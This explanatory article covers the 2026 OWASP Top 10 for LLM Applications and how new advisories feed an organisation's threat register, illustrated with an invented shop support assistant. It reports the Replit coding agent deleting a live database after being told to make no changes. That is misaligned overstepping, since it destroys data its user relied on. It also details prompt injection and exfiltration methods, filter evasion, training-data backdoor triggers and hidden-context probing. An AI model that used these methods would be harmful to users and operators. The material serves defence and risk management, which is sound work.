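# The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, and how new security guidance changes an organisation's AI threat register

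## What are the OWASP list, an advisory and a threat register?

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of the ten main security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM application is any software that sends input to such a model and uses its output, such as a customer-service bot or a tool that summarises contracts. Security teams use the list to check that they have not overlooked a known risk, and some tie their tests, controls and supplier questionnaires to its numbering.

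OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community that publishes free articles, tools and documentation on software security. A US non-profit, the OWASP Foundation, has supported it since 2004. Its best-known publication is the Top 10 for web applications, which is older than the LLM list. Nothing OWASP publishes has legal force, and OWASP describes the LLM list in its repository as an awareness document for developers. Respan (2026), which sells adversarial testing of AI agents, says auditors and corporate buyers still treat OWASP's material as a baseline.

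### Three editions

Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at the software company Contrast Security, wrote version 0.1 of the OWASP list alone over one weekend in spring 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. OWASP (2023) announced a project around it and released version 0.5 five weeks later. Version 1.0 followed in August 2023.

The second edition came out in November 2024 but is dated 2025. It had two new entries, which OWASP (2024) explained in its announcement. OWASP added System Prompt Leakage because many developers had assumed that outsiders couldn't get the system prompt, the standing instructions they give a model, and incidents had shown that they could. It added Vector and Embedding Weaknesses because people had asked for guidance on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents from a store and adds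 them to the model's input before it answers. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*, Wilson said some form of RAG was by then the default design for company LLM applications. To make room, OWASP merged Model Theft into Unbounded Consumption and divided Insecure Plugin Design between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain. Sensitive Information Disclosure rose from sixth place to second, and Supply Chain from fifth to third. Wilson said Supply Chain rose because the risk had been mostly theoretical in 2023 but had since produced real cases of poisoned models and tainted datasets.

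By March 2025 the list was one of several publications, and OWASP renamed the whole effort the OWASP GenAI Security Project (OWASP, 2025). The project claimed more than 5,500 members in November 2024 and more than 30,000 in September 2026, though the newer figure counts members on LinkedIn (OWASP, 2026). Hundreds of experts contributed to the 2026 list. Sponsors help pay for the work, and many of them, such as Palo Alto Networks and HiddenLayer, sell products that defend against the risks on the list.

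The third and current edition is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). It kept all ten categories from 2025, renamed one and changed the rank of eight. Earlier editions ranked the risks solely by a vote of practitioners, but this one gives a quarter of the weight to a record of real incidents. OWASP added newer kinds of attack to existing entries. For example, Prompt Injection now covers instructions hidden in an image or audio file. According to Respan, OWASP did this because thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain.

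The table lists the 2026 entries beside their 2025 numbers and names. The descriptions are shortened versions of OWASP's own, as reported by Respan and by *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) from Invicti, another security vendor.

| 2026 edition | 2025 edition | What the entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection | LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection | Input that makes a model behave in ways the developer did not intend |
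| LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data that reaches a channel nobody authorised |
| LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| LLM04:2026 Supply Chain | LLM03:2025 Supply Chain | Compromised or falsely labelled models, datasets and add-ons from outside |
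| LLM05:2026 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning | Corrupted data or tuning that plants errors or hidden triggers |
| LLM06:2026 Unbounded Consumption | LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs, blocks the service or lets an attacker clone the model |
| LLM07:2026 Misinformation | LLM09:2025 Misinformation | Wrong output, credible enough that a person or a program acts on it |
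| LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure | LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage | Extraction of instructions, tool descriptions and other input not meant for the user |
| LLM09:2026 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Weak points in the similarity search that selects what the model receives |
| LLM10:2026 Improper Output Handling | LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling | Model output that goes on to a browser, database or other program without checks |

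An identifier is ambiguous without its year. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and means Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition, so anyone who looks up LLM06 from an old test report in the new list will find the wrong risk. An entry can also cover more after moving down the list. Improper Output Handling fell five places, the furthest of any entry, but OWASP widened what it covers.

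The 2026 edition also has a clearer scope, because in December 2025 the same project published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. An agent is an LLM application that chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers the model as a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model can act, with tools to call and memory that lasts between sessions. Many real systems fit both descriptions, and OWASP advises reading the two lists together.

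### Why LLM applications needed their own list

Much of web security depends on keeping commands separate from data. If a website searches its customer database for whatever name a visitor types, and its code is careless, a visitor can type a database command instead and get the database to run it. Programmers solved this with the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately so that the database never treats the text as a command. Output encoding is a comparable defence for browsers, which lets them tell a page's formatting code from its text.

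A language model receives the system prompt, the user's message, any retrieved documents, tool results and the earlier conversation as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Developers mark where each part came from, and model makers train models to give the system prompt more weight, but this is a learned tendency that no mechanism enforces. A model may therefore follow a sentence in a retrieved web page if it is worded like an instruction. OWASP concedes in its 2026 entry on prompt injection that there is no clean equivalent to a parameterised query, which keeps user input separate from commands in a database.

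Other differences follow from how people build these applications. An instruction injected into long-term memory or a document store can affect every later session that reads from it. If the model's output triggers tools, the possible damage extends to anything the application's credentials give access to. And because large models are expensive to run, an attacker can run up a large bill for the operator while spending almost nothing.

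OWASP's repository describes the entries as related to those in its other Top 10 lists, and the project's purpose as working out how familiar weaknesses affect LLM applications. The case for a separate list is strongest for entries that stem from the missing boundary between instructions and data, especially Prompt Injection. It is weaker for Unbounded Consumption, because any team running a web service already knows most of the controls, such as limits on input size, caps on requests and timeouts.

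### A support assistant

In an invented example, an online shop runs a support assistant that reads customers' emails, retrieves the shop's policy documents, remembers past sessions and can issue refunds. Outpost24's *OWASP Top 10 LLM Risks Explained* uses a very similar assistant, connected to customer records and billing, to illustrate how prompt injection could lead to unauthorised refunds. Data moves through the shop's assistant as follows.

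1. A customer writes to the support address. Ordinary program code picks up the email and looks up the sender's orders.
2. The code searches a store of policy documents for the passages closest in meaning to the email, and fetches the notes that the assistant kept from earlier sessions with the same customer.
3. The code joins everything into a single input: the system prompt, descriptions of the tools, the policy passages, the order details, the old notes and the email itself. It sends this input to a model that the shop rents from an outside provider.
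4. The model returns text, which is either a reply to the customer or a request to use a tool, such as a refund of £40 on a given order. The code passes a refund request to the payment system under the shop's own credentials and feeds the result back to the model.
5. The code emails the reply to the customer and stores a short summary of the exchange, written by the model, for next time.

Outsiders can get text into this flow at more places than the inbox. Anyone can send an email to step 1, and its text goes into the same input as the shop's refund rules. The email also affects the summary in step 5, which goes back into the model's input weeks later under the harmless-sounding label "notes". Outside text can also enter through the shop's own policy store if staff load a supplier's warranty terms into it.

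Data leaves the system in the reply, the refund and the stored summary. The customer normally sees only the reply. Most of what the model received in step 3 is hidden context, the part of a model's input that the user does not see. Here it includes the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the retrieved policy text.

The assistant is an agent by the definition above because it can move money through a tool. It is also an ordinary LLM application connected to a mailbox, so the shop needs both OWASP lists.

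### Threat models and threat registers

A threat model analyses one system: what it holds, who could attack it, by what paths, and what stops them. The support assistant holds customers' addresses and order histories, and it can pay out refunds. The likely attackers include a dishonest customer who wants money and a stranger who wants other people's data. The paths are the ones in the data flow. The defences might include a cap on refunds, or a check on whose orders the code will look up.

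OWASP's list helps in writing a threat model, but it isn't one itself because it doesn't describe a particular system. Respan suggests going through the ten entries and naming the application feature that makes each one reachable, such as the policy store for LLM09:2026 or the refund tool for LLM03:2026. If no feature makes an entry reachable, either the entry is out of scope or somebody may have forgotten part of the system.

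A threat register is the maintained table of threats that an organisation draws from its threat models. Where the threat model explains how the support assistant could fail, the register records who is answerable for each failure and when they must look at it again. It covers all of the organisation's systems, so the support assistant's rows sit beside those for the payroll software. Each row has an owner, a score, controls and a review date; the other fields vary from one organisation to the next. One row for the shop could read like this:

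| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | SA-04 |
| System | Support assistant |
| Threat | A customer's email contains text that works as an instruction to the model, and the assistant issues a refund the customer is not owed |
| Path | Email, then model input, then refund tool |
| Catalogue entries | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection; LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency |
| Owner | Head of support systems |
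| Score | Likelihood 4 × impact 3 = 12 (out of 25) |
| Controls | Program code checks the order and the amount before payment; a member of staff approves any refund above £50 |
| Review date | 1 December 2026 |

The score multiplies two judgements, each on a scale of one to five. It is useful for little more than sorting rows, since nobody has measured the 4 or the 3. The controls are in program code and a human approval, and neither depends on the model obeying its instructions. The catalogue entries include their year and serve as labels for finding and comparing rows. The register describes the threat itself in the shop's own terms.

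### Three kinds of advisory

A threat register goes out of date when the organisation changes its systems or when somebody outside it publishes a new advisory (any public security notice). Advisories are flaw notices, catalogue revisions or new guidance, and each type requires different work.

An advisory describes a specific defect in a specific product. It usually has a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public numbering system for known flaws. CVE-2025-32711, nicknamed EchoLeak, dates from June 2025 and concerned Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software. Hive Security, a security blog, describes the attack. The attacker emails a Microsoft 365 user, Copilot processes the email while summarising the mailbox, and files from the user's company storage go to the attacker, although the user never opened the message. The flaw scored 9.3 on CVSS, the usual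 ten-point severity scale. An organisation that receives an advisory has to find out whether it runs the product and whether a fix is available. The invented shop does not use Copilot, so it has nothing to patch. But its own assistant also reads mail from strangers, so the advisory is still a reason to look at row SA-04 of its threat register.

A catalogue revision is a new edition or release of a list of risks or attack techniques, such as OWASP's 2026 edition. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, also publishes such revisions. It maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods that attackers use against AI systems. Each entry, called a technique, describes one method and has a stable identifier.

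New guidance recommends ways to do something, such as test an application or assign responsibility for its risks. Much of it comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, and a companion document on generative AI, numbered AI 600-1. OWASP also issues guidance in addition to its lists. In September 2026 its GenAI project announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard deals with enforcing limits on agents while they run.

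OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST mostly publish catalogues and guidance, which don't report flaws in particular products. A headline such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* could be mistaken for a warning about a new vulnerability in a product, but the news was a new edition of the OWASP list. Its release didn't change how safe the shop's assistant was, and there was nothing to patch. The shop did need to review its register, because any row still marked LLM06:2025 for Excessive Agency needed the label LLM03:2026, and the wider entries might describe a threat the shop had never recorded.

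## Which risks come from what the application reads, stores and reveals?

Six of the ten entries in the 2026 edition concern the text and data that go into an LLM application, the stores and components it depends on, and the information it reveals. These entries overlap a good deal. An attack can start under one and end under another, so a row in a threat register may need two or three labels.

### Prompt Injection (LLM01:2026)

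OWASP defines prompt injection as input that makes a model behave in ways the developer did not intend. Respan reports that, under the 2026 wording, the input need not come from the user or be readable or even visible to a person. The definition therefore covers retrieved documents, tool results, images, audio, video, the model's intermediate reasoning and anything the application has stored in memory.

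In a direct injection, the attacker is the user or someone with the user's access. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* gives the example of a person who tells a support chatbot to ignore its earlier guidance, search private data stores and send emails. OWASP counts jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model break its safety rules, as direct injection.

In an indirect injection, the model takes in text from an outside source that the user neither wrote nor saw. This is usually the more serious problem for a business, because the victim is an honest user and the attacker never has to log in. One common version steals data by means of an image link:

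1. The attacker puts instructions on a web page, or in an email, that an assistant is likely to process.
2. A user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary. The application fetches the page and adds it to the model's input.
3. The model follows the instructions and includes an image in its answer. The image's web address points to the attacker's server, and the model has added private text to the end of it.
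4. The user's chat window loads the image automatically. Its request for the image carries the private text to the attacker.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, could let an attacker extract secrets without any action from the user. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10*, a guide from a cloud security company, calls it the first confirmed indirect injection of this kind against a live product. The guide says the demonstrated attack got secrets out through rendered Markdown, the simple formatting code that chat applications turn into headings, links and images. Microsoft patched the flaw in May 2025.

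EchoLeak was a demonstration, but attackers have tried the method too. Wiz reports that in April 2026 the research group Forcepoint X-Labs catalogued ten indirect injections found in circulation. Some used web page styling to hide text from human readers, and others put white text on a white background in a PDF. These examples show that people are planting such text, but not how often it works.

HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that teaches hacking, notes that some characters in Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, are invisible on most screens. An attacker can also use these to hide an instruction inside a sentence that looks harmless to a reviewer. Stripping most of these characters before the text reaches the model takes little effort and is worth doing, although it doesn't stop instructions written in plain words.

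An injection can happen without malicious intent. In another of OWASP's 2025 examples, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to identify job applications written with AI. An applicant unaware of this asks a model to improve a CV for the job, and the model follows the instruction in the advertisement.

#### Images and audio

OWASP uses the term "cross-modal" for the image and audio attacks it added in 2026. A model that accepts images converts them into the same kind of numerical input as text, so words in a photograph can influence it much as typed words would. Speech in an audio file can do the same.

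Invicti describes this route as increasingly viable and mostly undefended. For example, if the invented shop's support assistant accepts photographs of damaged goods, a filter that checks the text of each email will not check the small print on a parcel label in the attached picture. The shop could extract the words from every image and run them through the same filter. But the extraction program may miss or misread words that the model can read in a faint or distorted picture, and an attacker needs only one such picture.

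#### Injections that persist in memory

Most injections end with the session, but one that gets into stored memory can affect later sessions. The shop's assistant is exposed to this because it stores summaries that the model writes. An attacker could word an email so that the summary falsely records, for example, that the shop has already promised the customer special treatment. When the assistant loads that summary in a later session, the original email is no longer there for a filter to check, and the false statement is labelled as the shop's own.

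Deleting the email doesn't help at that point. The shop has to find every note that came from it, which it can do only if the code recorded which session produced each note. A stricter design has ordinary code write the notes from known facts, such as the order number, the amount and the date, but the assistant then loses useful details that a free-form summary would have kept.

How far the damage spreads depends on who shares the memory. The shop keeps separate notes for each customer, so a false note affects only the attacker's later conversations. If all customers share a document store, one planted passage could influence the answer to any customer whose question leads the application to retrieve it.

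#### How well the defences hold

According to HackerDNA, OWASP admits at the start of its prevention guidance that there is no reliable way to prevent injections today. The available defences stop some injections or limit the harm when one succeeds.

Filters are the most common defence. An input filter scans incoming text for anything that resembles an instruction to the model and blocks it. An output filter checks the model's answer or tool request before the application acts on it. Many filters are themselves language models that process the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to fool them too.

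Filters do worst against attackers who adapt, because someone whose message fails can easily reword it and try again. Wiz says rigorous benchmarking shows that prompt firewalls, a trade name for such filters, still leave applications exposed to attacks that adapt to them. HackerDNA also says that input filters become less effective, but doesn't say by how much. Both companies make money from security.

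Suppose a filter stops 99 in every 100 attempts. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and one who makes 500 has a more than 99% chance. Real attempts aren't independent. Crude rewordings tend to fail together, while an attacker who learns from each refusal does better than these figures suggest. Either way, a filter that performs very well on a list of old attacks may fail within an afternoon against a patient attacker.

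Respan, whose own product changes tactics when a target refuses, warns that a resistance rate summarises one run with one scope and one budget. If a supplier claims that its filter blocks 99% of attacks, a buyer should ask whether the testers knew how the filter worked and how many tries they had.

Another defence, often called the dual-LLM pattern, divides the work between two models. One reads the customer's email but has no tools, and it can return only a form with fixed fields, such as an order number and a reason chosen from a short list. The other can request a refund but never receives the email, so an instruction in the email can't reach it directly. The attacker can still get false values into the form, and the assistant can't handle a complaint that the form has no field for.

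OWASP also cites a check devised by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about LLM security. An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" if it has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. HackerDNA says that removing any one of the three closes an attacker's high-impact route.

The shop's assistant has all three. It has to read and answer customers' emails, so the shop has to limit the private data it can reach. Ordinary code can restrict the assistant to the verified sender's orders, so that a successful injection exposes little that the attacker couldn't have seen anyway. The shop has to verify the sender because anyone can forge the sender's address on an email. It can also narrow the outside channel by sending replies as plain text, without images for a mail program to load.

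Willison's check mainly covers data theft, so HackerDNA's claim for it is too broad. An attacker could still use instructions hidden in an email to get a refund from an assistant that had no private data to leak. The refund tool therefore needs its own controls.

Since some injections will succeed, the application also needs logs detailed enough to reconstruct what happened. *2. Input threats*, part of a separate OWASP guide to AI security, recommends logging request rates and session identifiers, along with each tool call, its arguments, the identity behind it and whether a human approved it. A burst of similar refused messages from one account is a fair sign that someone is adapting an attack. The logs will contain private data, so they need protection too.

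### Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09:2026)

The shop's assistant uses embeddings to find policy passages. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "My kettle arrived smashed" would get numbers close to those for the shop's policy on damaged goods, although the two share hardly any words. The passages' embeddings are kept in a database called a vector store. When an email arrives, the application computes its embedding, searches the store for the most similar ones and adds the matching passages to the model's input.

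OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers weaknesses in how an application generates, stores or retrieves vectors and embeddings, which let someone insert harmful content, manipulate the output or reach sensitive information. Respan distinguishes these attacks from prompt injection because they exploit the way similarity search works, and many succeed even if the retrieved text contains no instructions.

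#### How one customer's documents reach another

Suppose a software company runs support assistants for many retailers and keeps all their documents in one vector store to save money. Each retailer is a tenant of that store. Documents can leak between tenants as follows:

1. A user at one retailer asks about a supplier's prices.
2. The store finds the ten nearest passages among all the retailers' documents.
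3. The application removes any passages that belong to other retailers. If the programmers forgot this step, or the code identifies the tenant wrongly, a competitor's contract goes into the model's input and may turn up in the answer.
4. If the step works, the user might get three passages instead of ten. The missing seven reveal that other retailers hold documents on the same subject.

HackerDNA says similarity search frequently runs across the whole index before the application applies access control, and that the number of results, the pattern of similarity scores and the response time can all reveal information about documents the user never sees. A user who asks many slightly different questions can learn a good deal about those documents.

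The remedy is to restrict the search itself to documents the user may read, or to give each tenant a separate store. Separate stores cost more to run, but a restricted search depends on the code identifying the right tenant every time. The code must take the tenant's identity from the user's login, because a prompt injection can change an identity supplied by the model.

Similar leaks can happen outside the main store, for example in a semantic cache, which saves answers and reuses them when a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one. If the cache reuses answers regardless of who asked, one customer may receive an answer that contains another's address. Microsoft's *MCP10*, a guide for systems that connect models to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, calls for strong isolation at every layer that stores or processes context. It recommends labelling each cache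 entry with both the tenant and the user. Microsoft adds that its Azure cloud has no built-in way to tell whose data is whose. Scanning each reply for personal data just before it is sent can catch some mistakes, but Microsoft treats this as a last resort.

Embeddings need protection too, even though they look like anonymous lists of numbers. SC Media, a trade publication, describes inversion attacks that reconstruct the original data from its embedding. It also reports that when a shared store holds contradictory documents from different sources, the model can give wrong or outdated answers.

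#### The recorded flaws

The recorded flaws in vector databases are fairly ordinary. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26190*, a notice from Croatia's national computer emergency team, describes one in Milvus, an open-source vector database. Versions before 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 opened a management port by default and offered Milvus's full programming interface there without a login. Anyone who could reach the port could alter data and manage credentials. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

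Vulners' *CVE-2026-54019 Open WebUI* describes a failure to keep tenants' data separate in Open WebUI, a platform that organisations run on their own machines. Its developers had added checks on who could read each document collection, but users could bypass them when Milvus stored several tenants' data together, because the checks let through some collection names they didn't recognise. Version 0.9.6 fixed this. According to HackerDNA, the OWASP entry cites two more flaws, CVE-2025-64513 in Milvus and CVE-2025-69286 in the retrieval program RAGFlow, both with a severity of 9.3.

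Missing logins and faulty permission checks are familiar errors in web software. A team with limited time should therefore update its vector store, close unneeded ports and test the separation between tenants before worrying about anyone reversing its embeddings.

The sources differ on whether the 2026 edition widened this entry. Invicti lists its scope as unchanged. But OWASP wrote the 2025 version around retrieval systems, and Respan says the current one also covers agent memory, semantic caches and programs that use embeddings to find duplicates. Either way, a team that keeps an agent's memories in a vector store has the same weaknesses and should include them in its threat model.

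### Supply Chain (LLM04:2026)

Those flaws were also a supply chain problem for any company that installed Milvus, because they came with third-party software. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* explains that machine learning extends supply chain risk beyond faulty code, because outsiders can also tamper with the models and data that a team downloads.

Few companies train a large model from scratch. Most rent one, or download one and adjust it, often with an adapter. An adapter is a small file of extra weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) that changes how a base model responds. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made adapters cheap to produce, and people share them on platforms such as Hugging Face. Respan notes that these platforms also merge models and convert them between file formats, which gives an attacker chances to tamper with a model without touching the victim's code.

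The most direct attack uses the file format. Older model files often use pickle, a Python format that can contain program code as well as data. An attacker can publish a useful-looking model with malicious code inside, which runs with the engineer's access when an engineer loads the model. SC Media recommends safetensors, a format that stores only weights, and scanners that hold back a new adapter until a person has checked it.

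A safer format prevents one kind of attack, but the weights may still contain a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular signal. No reviewer can find it by looking through billions of numbers. HackerDNA points out that an attacker can also place a backdoor in the computational graph of an ONNX file, which records the steps of a model's calculation.

Another attack exploits coding assistants' tendency to sometimes name software packages that don't exist. Attackers find names that models tend to invent and publish malicious packages under them. A programmer who installs whatever the assistant suggests then downloads the attacker's code. OWASP calls this slopsquatting. The defence is an approved list of packages, with a human check before anything new is added. This slows programmers down, and the check must cover more than whether the package exists,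 because the attacker may already have published it.

In the 2026 edition, OWASP widened the entry to cover mislabelled model files. Publishers state where a model came from in its model card, but the card doesn't prove it. A team can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, when it tests the model and compare it with the hash of the file that goes live. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since the test, but not that the file was safe to begin with. A digital signature confirms who published the file, which helps only if the publisher is trustworthy and hasn't been hacked.

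The invented shop rents its model and never handles the model file, so it can't check any hashes. It can ask the provider for a version that won't change and repeat its tests before moving to a new one. It still has to trust what the provider says about what went into the model.

### Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026)

In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts data or a model so that the harmful behaviour becomes part of the system. A model poisoned in training keeps that behaviour even when none of the attacker's text is in its input, whereas a prompt injection has to arrive in the input each time or sit in a store that feeds it.

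Poisoning can happen at any stage where an application takes in or reuses data, including the first training of a model, later fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular task) and the creation of embeddings. Suppose the shop fine-tunes a model on its past support conversations:

1. An attacker holds a series of ordinary-looking conversations with the shop, each of which contains the same odd phrase and ends in a generous refund.
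2. The shop adds these conversations to its training examples without checking them.
3. The model learns to associate the phrase with generous refunds.
4. The shop tests the new model on typical emails. None contains the phrase, so the results look normal.
5. The attacker uses the phrase.

Step 4 makes poisoning hard to catch. Testers can try thousands of prompts and still miss a trigger they have no reason to guess. For this reason, HackerDNA calls behavioural testing alone a weak assurance. It also notes that a team can't patch a poisoned model as it would a program. The team has to recheck the data, retrain the model or replace it. The shop would be in a much better position if it had recorded where each training example came from and kept an earlier version of the model to return to.

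Poisoned documents in a retrieval store are easier to deal with, because staff can delete them and rebuild the index, but they have to notice them first. If a supplier's warranty terms state a false refund period, the assistant will repeat it. A prompt injection filter won't catch the error, because the text contains no instruction. The shop needs to limit who can add documents, and ideally a second person should approve each addition.

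OWASP acknowledged in the 2025 edition that this entry and Supply Chain share some risks. A poisoned model from an outside publisher fits both, but the contaminated support emails fit only this entry because they came through the shop's own inbox.

The 2026 edition added fine-tuning subversion, in which an attacker uses the tuning process to remove a model's safety behaviour or install a trigger. Teams that tune a model usually test whether it improved at the task. They also need to repeat the safety tests that the original model passed. Those tests can reveal that tuning removed a general refusal, but they are no better than other tests at finding a secret trigger phrase.

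### Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02:2026)

This entry describes an outcome in which confidential, regulated or proprietary data reaches an unauthorised channel. Several of the attacks above can cause it. EchoLeak, for example, used indirect prompt injection to disclose data.

Data often leaks without an attacker. For example, a company might connect an assistant to a shared drive whose permissions have been too loose for years. When an employee asks about pay, the search finds a spreadsheet of salaries and the assistant summarises it accurately. HackerDNA says most real leaks happen this way, with retrieval working as designed on documents that should never have been indexed. The employee could perhaps have opened the spreadsheet before, but would have had to know it existed.

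A model can also reveal data from its training, because large models memorise some passages word for word. In November 2023, researchers found that asking gpt-3.5-turbo, then a widely used OpenAI model, to repeat a word over and over could make it recite such passages. They extracted more than 10,000 unique examples for about $200. The OWASP entry still cites this result, although the model is now old and the figure is a poor guide to current ones. Any company that fine-tunes a model on customer records faces the same kind of risk, because a user may be able to extract some of them. Removing personal data before training is far safer than relying on the model to withhold it.

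According to Respan, the channels in the 2026 entry include the arguments a model sends to a tool, its reasoning traces, retrieved passages, logs and embeddings. For example, a support assistant might keep a customer's address out of its reply but still write it to a log that every engineer in the company can read.

An application can also leak information through channels other than text, such as response time. To save money, a service may cache its work on recent inputs, which lets it respond faster when the same text comes up again. If customers share that cache, an attacker can send a guess and time the response. A quick response suggests that somebody else recently sent the same text. The length of a response and the probabilities a model assigns to its words can also leak information.

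OWASP recommends treating each of these channels as an output and applying the same data classification and redaction rules as for the reply. Redaction works well on data with a fixed format, such as card numbers. It is much less reliable for a sentence that identifies someone without naming them, or for a trade secret described in ordinary words. Redaction also doesn't prevent leaks through timing. The practical fix for those is to stop customers from sharing a cache, which makes the application somewhat slower.

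The strongest control is to keep the data out of the assistant's reach. The shop's code loads only one customer's orders, so the assistant has no other customer's orders to disclose, however cleverly someone asks. This works less well for an office assistant meant to search everything its user can open. In that case, the company has to correct the file permissions, which can take months.

### Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08:2026)

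The 2026 edition widened this entry from the system prompt to all hidden context, including any workflow rules the application gives the model. This context is exposed when somebody extracts, infers or reconstructs it.

OWASP tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover hidden context and to treat none of it as secret. This is because the model has to process the shop's refund rules to apply them, and it can repeat or paraphrase anything in its input. A developer can instruct it not to reveal the rules, but that instruction is more text in the same input, and a prompt injection may override it.

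An attacker may be able to work out the rules in a system prompt without seeing its text. Suppose the shop's system prompt includes an instruction to pass refund claims above £50 to staff. Someone who makes several claims for different amounts, and notes which ones a person answers, will soon work out the limit.

The harm from exposed hidden context depends on what the developers put in it. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from a security training company, gives three hypothetical examples. In one, a system prompt contains an API key, a password that programs use to connect to a service, and the attacker uses it to access that service directly. In another, the prompt names an internal code for premium customers, and the attacker uses it to pose as one of them. In the mildest, the attacker learns only the names of the assistant's tools and the details each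 one requires, which aren't confidential but can make the attacker's next injection much more precise.

Invicti says OWASP treats exposure of the system prompt mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, with a severity that ranges from informational to critical. This range is sensible because a company can let anyone read a system prompt that only asks for a friendly tone.

The main mitigation is to keep passwords, connection details and internal role structures out of the model's input. Developers should enforce any rule that matters in ordinary code, which applies it whether or not the attacker knows about it. SecureFlag also advises developers to give the model only the tools each task needs, and to limit the rate of requests to slow down probing.

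Even when code enforces a rule, knowing the rule can help an attacker get around it. The shop's program will hold every refund above £50 for approval, as row SA-04 of its register requires, but an attacker who has worked out the limit can make five claims of £45 instead. To stop that, the code has to add up each customer's refunds over a period, and the shop has to set a limit on the total, assuming that customers will find it out too.

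## Which risks come from what the application outputs, does and spends?

A customer who works out the shop's £50 limit can profit from it only because the support assistant can pay out money. The other four entries in the 2026 edition cover consequences like this, which come from what an LLM application does with the model's output and what it spends to produce it.

### Excessive Agency (LLM03:2026)

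An application has excessive agency if its model can do more than the task requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever the cause. Possible causes include an attacker's prompt injection, a compromised tool and a well-meant but badly worded request.

OWASP gives three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide from a security testing company, distinguishes them using a tool that summarises email and only needs to read messages. If the tool can also send messages, it has too much functionality. If it can send them as any user, it has too many permissions, and if it sends them without anyone's approval, it has too much autonomy. The table applies the same test to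 a carelessly built version of the shop's refund tool.

| Root cause | Fault in the refund tool | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Excess functionality | It can send money to any card, because the shop installed a general-purpose payment tool | Offer the model a single function that refunds an order to the card that paid for it |
| Excess permission | It uses an account that can refund any customer's order | Give it a credential that works only on the verified sender's orders |
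| Excess autonomy | It pays at once, whatever the amount | Require staff approval above £50 and cap each customer's total |

Fixing one fault leaves the others in place. If the tool can send refunds only to the original card but can still access every order, an attacker could make the shop lose money by refunding thousands of strangers, even though the attacker would gain nothing.

One well-known case involved no attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his project's live database after he told it to make no changes. His instruction was only text in the model's input, and the agent's credentials still allowed the deletion. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones, which removes the agent's permission to delete live data.

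It is hard to say how often this happens. Identra's *What is excessive agency?* cites a 2025 survey for SailPoint, which sells software that controls access to company systems. In it, 80% of companies said their agents had taken unintended actions, and 39% said agents had accessed systems without authorisation. The figures suggest the problem is common, but an unintended action could be anything from a misfiled document to a deleted database.

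#### Controls on actions

OWASP's main advice is to give the model fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions. Google gives Android developers much the same advice in *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*. Citadelo adds that tools should run with the rights of the person asking, so the agent can't do more than that person could. It also reports that OWASP warns against open-ended tools, such as those that run any command or fetch any web address, because nobody can list in advance what they might do.

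Respan recommends sending each privileged request through a deterministic policy engine, which is ordinary code that checks the request against fixed rules just before it is carried out and always gives the same answer to the same request. The shop's version would confirm that the order belongs to the sender, that the shop hasn't already refunded it and that the amount is no more than the customer paid, but it couldn't verify that the kettle arrived broken.

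A member of staff can make that judgement, but someone who approves 200 refunds a day may stop reading the requests. The approval screen should show the original email and the order record, because if it shows only the model's summary of a complaint, an attacker who fools the model also fools the approver.

Citadelo says OWASP changed these controls very little from the 2025 edition. The 2026 entry mainly adds explicit references to OWASP's separate list for agents.

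### Unbounded Consumption (LLM06:2026)

This entry covers applications that don't adequately limit how much people can use a model. An attacker can exploit this to slow the service down, run up the operator's bill or copy the model. To copy it, the attacker sends many questions and uses the answers to train another model to behave similarly.

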